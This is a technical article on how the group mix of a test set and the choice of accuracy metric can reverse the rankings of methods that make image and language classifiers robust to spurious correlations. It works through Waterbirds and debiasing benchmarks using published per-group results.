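# How test-set group composition and metric choice change rankings of robustness methods

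## How group shares and metrics determine a ranking

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Researchers usually train one by empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusting the model to minimize its average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, on the training examples. The model can pick up a spurious correlation, a link between an attribute of a picture and its label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses the tench as one of its opening examples of a pattern that can raise a classifier's score on familiar pictures and lower it when the usual context is missing.

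Robustness methods are training procedures that reduce this dependence. Researchers rank them by accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. Some test examples follow the pattern in the training data and others break it, and a method that gains accuracy on the exceptions often loses a little on the rest. The final score therefore depends on how many examples of each kind the test set contains and on how researchers combine the separate scores. Changing either can reverse the ranking of two methods without retraining them.

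### Groups and four ways to score them

The usual example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds, and the background is the attribute that can mislead it. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

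Bird type and background divide the pictures into four groups. In this literature, a group is a subset of the data whose examples share an attribute value and, usually, a class label. The 4,795 training images are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups because they make up small shares of the training data and don't fit its dominant pattern, in which the background matches the bird type. A dataset's group composition is the set of shares of all its groups.

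Let $a_g$ be the accuracy on group $g$, the fraction of that group's test examples that the classifier gets right. Four common measures are functions of these per-group accuracies.

| Measure | Formula | Weight $w_g$ of group $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | $\sum_g w_g a_g$ | its share of the test set |
| Training-weighted accuracy | $\sum_g w_g a_g$ | its share of the training set |
| Group-balanced accuracy | $\sum_g w_g a_g$ | $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of groups |
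| Worst-group accuracy | $\min_g a_g$ | none |

Pooled accuracy is the share of correct answers over the whole test set. Training-weighted accuracy is used because some test sets have an artificial composition. Sagawa and colleagues gave each bird type in the Waterbirds test set equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure, and then weighted the groups by their training shares when they reported average accuracy. For MultiNLI, a language dataset in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, they split the examples at random, so the test shares match the training shares and pooled and training-weighted accuracy are nearly equal.

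*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports per-group accuracies for an ERM model on Waterbirds, which show how far apart the measures can be for a single model. The model was right on 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Weighted by the training shares, the average is 97.3%, which matches the figure in the paper's results table. The unweighted mean is 85.4%, and the lowest group accuracy is 72.6%.

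Anyone reusing these weights should check them first, because two papers assign the same four group sizes to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) both list the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water. With those weights, the same ERM model would have a training-weighted accuracy of 95.8%, a shift of 1.5 points that could easily reorder two close competitors.

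Papers use "adjusted accuracy" for two different quantities. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, use "adjusted average accuracy" for the training-weighted average, as many papers do. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, the paper behind the benchmark SubpopBench, use "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset. For the ERM model above, the first definition gives 97.3% and the second gives 85.4%. Seo and Han call the group-balanced figure "unbiased accuracy", while "balanced accuracy" in SubpopBench averages over classes and ignores the attribute. Even within one paper, the column heading "Average" can have two meanings, since Seo and Han use it for training-weighted accuracy on Waterbirds and for the ordinary average on their other datasets.

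### The share at which two methods change places

Take two methods, A and B, and a test set with two groups, a majority and a minority. The minority has share $w$. Suppose that B is $d_m$ points better than A on the minority and $d_M$ points worse on the majority. B's pooled accuracy minus A's is then

$$w\,d_m - (1-w)\,d_M .$$

This is positive exactly when

$$w > d_M/(d_M + d_m).$$

The fraction on the right is the crossing point. A leads when the minority share is smaller, B when it is larger.

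Suppose method A scores 98% on the majority and 60% on the minority, while method B scores 94% and 86%. B scores 4 points lower than A on the majority and 26 points higher on the minority, so the crossing point is a minority share of 4/30, or 13.3%, where both methods score 92.9% overall. A leads by 96.1% to 93.6% on a test set with a 5% minority, and B leads by 90% to 79% on an evenly split test set.

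The difference between the two scores is also equal to $(d_M + d_m)(w - w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the crossing point. In the invented case, each extra percentage point of minority share moves the difference 0.3 points in B's favour. The ratio of loss to gain determines where the order flips, so a method that trades a small loss for a large gain needs only a modest minority share to win. The lead then grows on either side of the crossing point at a rate set by the sum of loss and gain. A narrow lead may therefore be weak evidence about which method is better on either group, since it may only reflect a test-set composition near the crossing point.

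With two groups, group-balanced accuracy equals pooled accuracy at $w = 50\%$. It often ranks methods in the same order as worst-group accuracy, as it does for A and B, but not always. Suppose C scores 96% on the majority group and 70% on the minority, while D scores 80% and 76% (again invented). C has the higher group-balanced accuracy (83% to 78%), but D has the higher worst-group accuracy (76% to 70%). D overtakes C on pooled accuracy only if the minority makes up more than 72.7% of the test set.

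The same trade-off appears in real results on MultiNLI, where the misleading attribute is the presence of words such as "no" or "never", which are correlated with the contradiction label in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM on this dataset with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. ERM had higher average accuracy (82.8% against 81.4%), but group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy (77.7% against 66.4%). These figures are not enough to locate a crossing point, because the data has six groups and most of the per-group differences remain unknown.

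For any number of groups, B leads on a weighted average when $\sum_g w_g (b_g - a_g)$ is positive, where $b_g$ is B's accuracy on group $g$. With more than two groups there is no single critical share, because many compositions bring the sum to zero. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, also write average loss as group losses weighted by group shares, and they study the extreme case where one group is removed from the training data but left in the test set. That group's training share is zero, so training-weighted accuracy would leave out the group the experiment is designed to test. On Waterbirds, averaged over the choice of missing group, supervised logit adjustment had a higher average accuracy than their method, 89.3% against 87.1%, but their method had the highest worst-group accuracy of the five in the main comparison, at 78.7%.

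### When no weighting can reverse the order

Some rankings survive every change of composition. Suppose that method A is at least as accurate as B on every group, so that $a_g \ge b_g$ for all $g$. Multiply each inequality by a weight that is zero or positive and add them up, and A's weighted average comes out at least as high as B's, whatever the weights. The minimum obeys the same rule. If $h$ is A's worst group, then $a_h \ge b_h$, and $b_h$ cannot lie below B's own minimum. A may tie with B, but no weighting of the groups, and no minimum over them, can place it behind. (Precision, the fraction of a model's predictions for a class that are right, is not a weighted average of this kind.)

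If each of two methods beats the other on at least one group, their ranking by weighted average accuracy depends on the test set's composition. A test set drawn almost entirely from a group where one method is better will rank that method first. A table of per-group accuracies is therefore enough to determine whether the ranking depends on composition.

Even when average and worst-group accuracy favour the same method, a different mix of groups in the test set can reverse the ranking. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a MultiNLI model that gave every group equal weight. It scored lower than ERM on both average accuracy (81.2% to 82.8%) and worst-group accuracy (64.8% to 66.4%). They attribute this to the equal weights overemphasizing the rare group, which hurt performance on the others. If that is right, the reweighted model probably beats ERM on the rare group, and would rank above it on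 a test set with enough of those examples.

In practice a weaker condition may be enough. Someone who will use the classifier only where the minority share is under 10% can confidently choose the invented method A, because that whole range lies below the crossing point of 13.3%. This requires knowing the range, which is difficult.

### What worst-group accuracy guarantees

Worst-group accuracy is an answer to that difficulty. If the test set mixes the groups in proportions $q_g$, its pooled accuracy is $\sum_g q_g a_g$. An average cannot be smaller than its smallest term, and it equals that term when the whole weight falls on the worst group. Hence

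$$\min_q \sum_g q_g a_g = \min_g a_g ,$$

where $q$ ranges over all possible mixtures. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest pooled accuracy that any mixture of the groups can produce. Sagawa and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for loss: the expected loss is linear in the proportions, and a linear function on the set of mixtures takes its extreme value at a corner, where one group has all the weight. The invented method B will therefore score at least 86% on any mixture of the two groups, and A can promise only 60%.

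The guarantee holds only while the data inside each group stay the same. Mahajan and colleagues explicitly assume that, given the attributes, the distribution of inputs is identical in training and testing, and only the shares of the attribute combinations change. In Waterbirds, each group covers a narrow range of scenes, because the land backgrounds come only from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest, and the water backgrounds only from ocean and natural lake. A gull in a desert would nominally belong to the group of waterbirds on land, but the worst-group figure doesn't indicate how well the classifier would do on it. The formula also doesn't account for a change in the mix of species within the waterbirds.

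The minimum also covers only groups that somebody has defined. If a classifier fails on birds that are partly hidden by branches, those failures are averaged into the results for the four background groups. Sagawa and colleagues describe their method as a defence against spurious correlations specified in advance, and they leave other shifts to future work. They did test a milder problem, training with inexact groups. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to recognize blond hair and the misleading attribute is gender, they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Training with a rough proxy preserved most of the benefit, but measuring that benefit still required the correct gender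 labels.

One can also argue against using the worst mixture as the only standard, because a stream of pictures containing only waterbirds on land is unlikely and the minimum does not reflect accuracy on the other groups. The minimum can also be noisy if the worst group has few test examples. Seo and Han support this objection with a comparison on Waterbirds. A model trained on a subsample with equal group sizes had a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, and one trained on all the data with equal group weights had 86.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. But their training-weighted accuracies were 87.3% and 95.1%. Seo and Han conclude that worst-group accuracy should be reported with an average, and they propose a single score, robust coverage, that combines the two. Varying the scaling of a model's class scores gives a curve of the best worst-group (or group-balanced) accuracy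 it can reach at each level of average accuracy, and robust coverage is the area under that curve.

That argument seems right about ranking. Worst-group accuracy is the proper criterion for a user who knows nothing about the future group composition and wants to guard against the worst case, but few users are quite in that position.

### The methods under comparison

Several training methods have an objective that resembles one of the measures. ERM minimizes average loss under the training shares, which corresponds to training-weighted accuracy. Training with equal group weights corresponds to group-balanced accuracy, and group DRO corresponds to worst-group accuracy. The match is only approximate, because low loss on the training examples may not carry over to new ones, but it is a reason to expect the choice of measure to favour some methods.

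The comparisons include ERM, group DRO, four balancing schemes that Idrissi and colleagues tested side by side, JTT from Liu and colleagues, DFR from Kirichenko and colleagues, and LfF, which *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced.

| Method | What it does | Group labels for training? |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Minimizes the average loss over all training examples | No |
| Group DRO | Minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss | Yes |
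| Class reweighting | Weights or samples the examples so that all classes count equally | No |
| Group reweighting | Weights or samples the examples so that all groups count equally | Yes |
| Class subsampling | Discards examples until every class is as small as the smallest | No |
| Group subsampling | Discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest | Yes |
| JTT (just train twice) | Trains a first model briefly, then a second one with extra copies of the first one's errors | No |
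| LfF (learning from failure) | Trains a deliberately biased network and, beside it, a second one that puts more weight on examples where the biased one does badly | No |
| DFR (deep feature reweighting) | Trains by ERM, then refits only the last layer on group-balanced held-out data | Only for the held-out data |

Balancing the classes raises the weight of the smallest group much less than balancing the groups does. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images. Class reweighting gives waterbirds half of the total weight, but 95% of them are on water, so those on land get only about 2.5%. Group reweighting gives them 25%. Group subsampling also brings them to 25%, but it keeps only 56 images from each group, 224 in all, and discards about 95% of the training set. Seo and Han attribute the low average accuracy of their subsampled model to this loss of data.

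Group DRO keeps a running weight for each group and raises it whenever the group's loss is high. Sagawa and colleagues found that this barely improves worst-group accuracy when a large network is trained in the standard way. The network fits nearly every training example, so the loss falls close to zero in all groups and no longer shows which group is worst. On MultiNLI, worst-group test accuracy was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO. When they stopped training after three passes over the data instead of twenty, ERM barely changed, at 66.0%, while group DRO rose to 77.7%.

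JTT and LfF have to find the minority examples without group labels. Both rely on the fact that a model tends to learn an easy spurious pattern before it learns the real task. Nam and colleagues call examples bias-aligned if they follow the spurious correlation and bias-conflicting if they break it. Early in training, the loss drops quickly on bias-aligned examples and stays high on bias-conflicting ones.

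- JTT uses this once. It stops the first model early and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies. On Waterbirds this set caught 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up 19.1% of it.
- LfF uses it continuously. If $L_B$ is the biased network's loss on an example and $L_D$ the second network's, the example gets weight $L_B/(L_B + L_D)$ in training the second network. The weight is close to 1 when only the biased network fails.

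DFR is based on the observation that ERM often learns the useful features but gives the spurious ones too much influence in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues discard that layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on held-out data with equal group sizes. They repeat the fit ten times on different random subsets and average the results.

The "No" entries in the table cover only training. Researchers also choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and a stopping point, a step known as model selection. They usually do this by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues selected models on Waterbirds by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, and LfF's from 78.0% to 44.1%.

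Even the ERM baseline differs from paper to paper. Kirichenko and colleagues list it as a method that uses no group labels, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues tuned theirs on group-labelled validation data and got 85.5%.

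## Waterbirds: a test set balanced differently from its training set

In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images and 50% of the test images show a bird on the "wrong" kind of background. Averages weighted by the training shares and by the test shares can therefore rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, made the splits differ on purpose and accounted for this when they reported averages. Not all later papers have done so, and at least one published table mixes both kinds of average in one column.

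### Two compositions from one set of photographs

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds, which has an outline of every bird and an official split into training and test photographs. Sagawa and colleagues kept that split and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation. This left 4,795 images for training, 1,199 for validation and 5,794 for testing. Because they pasted the birds onto backgrounds themselves, they could choose how often the two matched. They used matching backgrounds for 95% of the birds in the training set and for half of each bird type in the validation and test sets.

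*ExMap* (2024), a paper on inferring groups from heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction, lists all the training and test counts, which match this description exactly.

| Group | Training images | Training share | Test images | Test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
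| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |

Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images and 22.2% of the test images, so the mix of bird types hardly changes and only the backgrounds shift. In the test set, each bird type appears equally often on land and water backgrounds, but the four groups are not equal in size because there are more landbirds than waterbirds. Pooled accuracy is therefore usually close to group-balanced accuracy, but not identical. For the ERM model whose per-group accuracies Liu and colleagues published, pooled accuracy comes to 85.9% and group-balanced accuracy to 85.4%.

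The even split makes the scores of the rare groups much more precise. With the training proportions, only 5% of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set would stand on land, which is about 64 images. An accuracy of 73% measured on 64 images has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, enough to hide the difference between many pairs of methods. The even split puts 642 waterbirds on land, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test set this way only for Waterbirds, where they controlled how the images were made, because they had no way to produce more examples of the rare groups in CelebA and MultiNLI.

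Because of the even split, accuracy over the whole test set no longer estimates accuracy on new images that resemble the training data. Training-weighted accuracy corrects this by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, and it still benefits from the more precise measurement of the rare groups.

### The same models under both averages

Under the training weights, the two minority groups together make up one twentieth of the score, so a one-point loss on the majority groups cancels a 19-point gain on the minority groups. Under the test composition, the same loss cancels a gain of only one point. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose 1.2 points of training-weighted accuracy but 11.1 points of pooled accuracy.

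Two invented models show the effect on a ranking. All figures are percentages.

| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Training-weighted | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 99 | 75 | 60 | 95 | 96.7 | 84.9 |
| Robust model | 94 | 92 | 90 | 93 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The ordinary model leads by 3 points on the first average and trails by almost 8 on the second. With the mix of bird types held fixed, the two models tie when mismatched birds make up about 18% of the images. Their share is well below 18% in the training set and well above it in the test set.

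Real models behave the same way, and two summary scores per robust method are enough to show it. For group DRO, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. Each of the four group accuracies must therefore lie between 91.4% and 100%, and their average under the training weights must be 93.5%. Pooled accuracy is lowest, at about 92.5%, if both minority groups are at 91.4%, and highest, at about 96.6%, if both are at 100%. The same calculation gives a range for JTT and LfF.

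| Method | Training-weighted | Worst-group | Pooled (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 72.6 | 85.9 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.5 to 96.6 |
| JTT | 93.3 | 86.7 | 90.1 to 96.5 |
| LfF | 91.2 | 78.0 | 84.9 to 95.5 |

ERM ranks first on training-weighted accuracy, but on pooled accuracy it is at least 6 points behind group DRO and at least 4 behind JTT, whatever their unpublished group scores were. LfF probably overtakes ERM too, but its two published scores are not enough to confirm this. If the composition changes linearly from the training mix to the test mix, ERM and group DRO swap ranks when mismatched birds make up between 17% and 22% of the images. Liu and colleagues copied the group DRO scores from the original Waterbirds paper, so the models in this table did not all come from the same series of training runs.

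*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) compared DFR with ERM group by group. DFR raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55% and also improved it on landbirds on water. It lost slightly on the two groups whose background matches the bird, but overall test accuracy rose. Weighting the groups by their training-set shares could easily reverse that result. If accuracy on landbirds on water rose as much as it did on waterbirds on land, an average loss of little more than one point on the matching groups would put ERM ahead.

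The same comparison reversed on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images in which coloured patches are the misleading attribute. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 64.38% to 85.84%, but its accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped enough to lower overall accuracy slightly. DFR's higher overall score on Waterbirds is therefore partly due to a test set in which half the examples come from the groups it helps.

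### Rankings in the published tables

Seo and Han trained six methods three times each on Waterbirds and reported three measures.

| Method | Training-weighted | Group-balanced | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.2 | 89.4 | 76.3 |
| Class reweighting | 97.1 | 89.1 | 76.1 |
| Group DRO | 95.8 | 92.5 | 88.0 |
| Group reweighting | 95.1 | 89.3 | 86.1 |
| Class subsampling | 93.8 | 84.9 | 72.8 |
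| Group subsampling | 87.3 | 88.2 | 86.5 |

Across the three columns, ERM falls from first to second to fourth, while group subsampling rises from last to fifth to second. Group subsampling is the only method in the table whose group-balanced accuracy is higher than its training-weighted accuracy, and the reason must be its low accuracy on the largest group, landbirds on land. The published scores imply that it classified at most 87.6% of these images correctly, although they are the easiest for a model trained in the ordinary way.

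Some pairs of methods keep the same order when the measure changes. Class subsampling scores below ERM on all three measures. ERM also stays ahead of group subsampling when all groups count equally, but only by 1.2 points, which is about the variation between runs. ERM's 1.4-point lead over group DRO in the first column is also uncertain, because the standard deviation of group DRO's score across the three runs is 1.8 points.

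In the final comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, the order of three methods by average accuracy is reversed when they are ranked by worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy was 97.0% for ERM, 95.1% for group reweighting and 93.5% for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, 88.0% and 91.4%, respectively. The gaps between methods are larger than the standard deviations, which are at most 0.3 points for average accuracy and 1.9 points for worst-group accuracy.

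Other experiments in the same paper show that group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy. Under a strong penalty on large network weights, it beat ERM on both the training-weighted average (96.6% against 95.7%) and the worst group (84.6% against 21.3%). Much of the later drop in average accuracy came from an extra adjustment that gives small groups more weight in training, because models tend to generalize less well on them. With the same strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. The strength of the adjustment was tuned for worst-group accuracy on validation data, which partly explains group DRO's low rank by average accuracy.

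The same experiments show that a training-weighted average can be high even when accuracy on a rare group is very low. After a single pass through the training data, ERM had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, while Group DRO had 93.2% and 86.0%. On average accuracy alone, the two methods look nearly equal, with ERM slightly ahead.

### One column, two kinds of average

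Some later papers also report the training-weighted average. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), for example, justifies it by the uncertainty in measuring small groups. That uncertainty is a reason to balance the test set, but not to weight the average, because weighting doesn't make a group's measured accuracy more precise. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues instead define average accuracy as accuracy over all samples, which on Waterbirds means the pooled figure.

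*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses both conventions in one table. Its method keeps an ERM network's feature extractor and replaces the last layer with an ensemble of classifiers, each of which assigns an image to the class with the nearest learned reference point. The table compares this method with baselines from SubpopBench and with scores from older papers. Some of the Waterbirds entries are shown below, with the probable meaning of each average.

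| Method | Listed average | Worst-group | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (SubpopBench) | 84.1 | 69.1 | Pooled |
| DFR (SubpopBench) | 92.2 | 89.0 | Pooled |
| ERM, longer training | 92.1 | 77.9 | Probably pooled |
| JTT | 93.3 | 86.7 | Training-weighted |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | Training-weighted |
| New ensemble, longer training | 96.0 | 94.1 | Probably pooled |

The JTT and group DRO figures are identical to those in the table by Liu and colleagues. The original authors describe the group DRO average as training-weighted. The JTT average almost certainly is too, because only the training weights reproduce the ERM average in the same column from the per-group accuracies. The two entries marked "probably pooled" come from new training runs. One is an ERM model with an average of 92.1%, while Seo and Han found a training-weighted average of 97.2% for an ERM model with a similar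 worst-group accuracy. This five-point gap is hard to explain if both averages use the training weights.

Read as a single ranking, the column puts ERM more than 9 points behind JTT and group DRO. If every entry used training weights, the SubpopBench ERM model would probably score near 97%, ahead of both. If every entry used pooled accuracy, ERM would still come last of the four older entries, but the order of the other three would be less certain. Group DRO would stay ahead of DFR, since its pooled accuracy is at least about 92.5%. JTT's pooled accuracy could be anywhere from 90.1% to 96.5%, so its listed lead of 1.1 points over DFR is hard to interpret.

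To and colleagues take the averages as evidence that their gains in robustness do not reduce general performance. The Waterbirds figures support this only weakly, because half of the test images come from the groups where a robust method gains most. CelebA is a better test because its official test set was not rebalanced. On CelebA, the new ensemble lowered average accuracy from 94.0% to 91.9% with the longer-trained network and from 95.0% to 89.8% with the standard one.

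A reader can often use the ERM baseline to tell which of the two averages a paper reports. With normal tuning, ERM's average on Waterbirds is about 97% when groups are weighted by their training-set proportions. An ERM average in the eighties or low nineties suggests pooled accuracy.

### What the balanced validation set contributes

The validation set has the same even split as the test set, which Sagawa and colleagues warn is unusual. Developers typically take a random part of their training data for validation, which is as skewed as the rest. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set so that they could compare ERM, reweighting and group DRO with stable hyperparameters. They expected tuning by worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

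The balanced validation set has roughly 135 images of waterbirds on land. If its 1,199 images had the same group proportions as the training set, only about 14 would be waterbirds on land, and misclassifying one more of them would lower that group's accuracy by 7 points.

Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on smaller and smaller parts of the balanced validation set. A tenth of the set contains around 13 waterbirds on land and 46 landbirds on water, about as many as a full-size skewed set would have. JTT's worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% when tuned on the whole set and 86.9% with a tenth of it, but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. A skewed validation set might therefore have been good enough for JTT, though not by a wide margin. The evidence is thin because there is only one tuning result at each size.

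The balance also affects tuning by average accuracy. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains pairs of classifiers to differ on data unlike the training set, chose hyperparameters by average validation accuracy on Waterbirds. It used the official validation split because that split has the same distribution as the target data. Average accuracy on that split gives mismatched birds half the weight, ten times their share in training. On a random part of the training data, it would give them a twentieth. The large losses that Liu and colleagues saw when they tuned JTT and LfF by average accuracy are easier to understand if their validation average used the training weights, as their test averages did.

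Some methods also train on the validation images. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the group-balanced data used to train DFR's last layer as typically much smaller than the training set. The Waterbirds validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set, but it contains about 600 mismatched birds, compared with 240 in the training set. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) follows earlier work in using half of the validation set to refit the last layer and the other half for model selection. Even that half has more waterbirds on land than the 56 available to group DRO during training. Differences between DFR and group DRO on Waterbirds may therefore partly reflect the number of rare examples available to each method.

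The even split can also substitute for group labels. When labels are missing, To and colleagues train their ensemble on class-balanced samples of the validation set. On Waterbirds, these samples are also nearly group-balanced, because each class is divided equally between the backgrounds. Group labels should therefore add little. With or without them, the ensemble built on the longer-trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, and DFR had 89.0%. On CelebA, where the validation set is skewed like the training set, group labels raised the ensemble from 84.6% to 90.3% and DFR from 73.7% to 86.3%. A developer whose only validation data is a random part of a skewed collection would probably see results closer to those on CelebA.

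## Tests made only of examples that break the spurious pattern

Half of the images in the Waterbirds test set show birds on mismatched backgrounds. Many papers in the related field of "debiasing" test only on bias-conflicting images, which break the spurious pattern. A classifier can then rank first even if it misclassifies most bias-aligned images, which follow the pattern.

### Four benchmarks and three scores

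Four datasets recur in this work, usually with 0.5% to 5% conflicting examples in the training set.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Name a handwritten digit | Colour of the digit | Aligned and conflicting |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | Conflicting only, or half aligned |
| Dogs & Cats | Dog or cat | Light or dark fur | Conflicting only |
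| BAR | Recognize one of six actions | Background | Conflicting only, or half aligned |

Colored MNIST is synthetic, while BFFHQ (Biased Flickr-Faces-HQ), Dogs & Cats and BAR (Biased Action Recognition) consist of photographs. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the aligned examples in BFFHQ as young women and old men, and those in Dogs & Cats as light-furred dogs and dark-furred cats. BAR's pictures come from two research collections and Google Image Search.

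The word "unbiased" is a poor guide to what a test set contains. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) applies it both to mixed test sets and to the conflicting-only ones for Dogs & Cats and BAR. *SelecMix* (2022) reserves it for mixed sets and says openly that its BFFHQ test contains only conflicting examples, following earlier work. Behind the word are three different scores:

- conflicting accuracy, which gives aligned examples no weight
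- accuracy on a balanced test set, where the weight depends on what the makers balanced
- the mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy, which gives each half the weight

Accuracy on the whole test set equals the mean of the aligned and conflicting accuracies on the mixed version of BFFHQ, which is half aligned, but the two can be far apart on Colored MNIST. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* describes the Colored MNIST test set as half aligned, but the accuracies published by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* imply that only about a tenth of their test images are aligned, as expected if all ten colours are equally common for every digit. With 0.5% conflicting training examples, their ERM model scored 27.0% on conflicting images and 34.6% on the whole test set. The mean of its aligned and conflicting accuracies was 63.5%.

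### What a zero weight rewards

A test made only of conflicting examples gives aligned ones no weight, so any gain on conflicting examples outweighs any loss on aligned ones. In a two-class task, this rewards a model for reversing the shortcut. A classifier that labels every light animal a cat and every dark one a dog would score 100% on a conflicting-only version of Dogs & Cats, although it uses only the animal's color. It would score zero on aligned images, so its mean accuracy over the two groups would be 50%, the same as for a classifier that follows the shortcut or guesses at random.

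Lee, Lee and colleagues scored the same nine methods on mixed test sets and on the conflicting examples alone. On BFFHQ with 1% conflicting training examples, LfF ranked last on the mixed test (73.4%) but third on conflicting examples (60.7%). ERM ranked seventh on the mixed test (78.1%) and last on conflicting examples (57.3%). LfF scored 12.8 points lower than ERM on aligned faces, so it beats ERM overall only when conflicting faces make up more than about 79% of the test set.

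The order of the nine methods didn't change on Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting examples in training, where the mixed test is already about 90% conflicting. On BFFHQ with 20% conflicting examples in training, ERM beats LfF on both kinds of face, so no weighting of the two can put LfF first.

### The BiasEdit comparison

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports aligned, conflicting and mean accuracy for nine methods on Colored MNIST, BFFHQ, Dogs & Cats and Waterbirds. The paper's own method, also called BiasEdit, uses a vision-language model to list what each training image contains, finds the attribute most informative about the class, and has an image editor make copies with that attribute or the class changed. An ordinary classifier then trains on the originals and the copies.

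Its rivals include LfF; LfF+BE, which removes probable conflicting examples from the data used to train LfF's biased network; and SelecMix, which blends pairs of training images. DFA swaps features between examples, SoftCon uses contrastive learning, BiasAdv adds adversarial images, and DeNetDM uses differences in network depth.

The table gives the Dogs & Cats results for training sets with 0%, 1% and 5% conflicting examples. Each cell shows conflicting, aligned and mean accuracy, in that order, averaged over three runs. Each run's results come from the checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) with the highest conflicting test accuracy, a selection rule that earlier papers also used.

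| Method | 0% conflicting | 1% conflicting | 5% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelecMix | 81.0 / 29.0 / 55.0 | 88.2 / 22.8 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 21.5 / 55.5 |
| LfF+BE | 74.9 / 39.0 / 57.0 | 83.3 / 29.0 / 56.2 | 88.2 / 24.7 / 56.4 |
| BiasEdit | 69.0 / 94.4 / 81.7 | 71.8 / 94.0 / 82.9 | 83.0 / 91.3 / 87.1 |
| LfF | 54.4 / 59.8 / 57.1 | 70.8 / 52.1 / 61.4 | 82.1 / 32.8 / 57.5 |
| DFA | 46.0 / 73.4 / 59.7 | 65.9 / 57.2 / 61.6 | 80.9 / 42.6 / 61.7 |
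| SoftCon | 33.1 / 85.7 / 59.4 | 41.6 / 90.0 / 65.8 | 73.8 / 96.1 / 84.9 |
| ERM | 25.8 / 93.5 / 59.7 | 37.9 / 93.4 / 65.6 | 59.9 / 95.5 / 77.7 |
| BiasAdv | 25.9 / 88.3 / 57.1 | 35.5 / 82.9 / 59.2 | 51.3 / 82.9 / 67.1 |
| DeNetDM | 23.0 / 93.9 / 58.5 | 29.1 / 94.0 / 61.5 | 49.9 / 93.2 / 71.6 |

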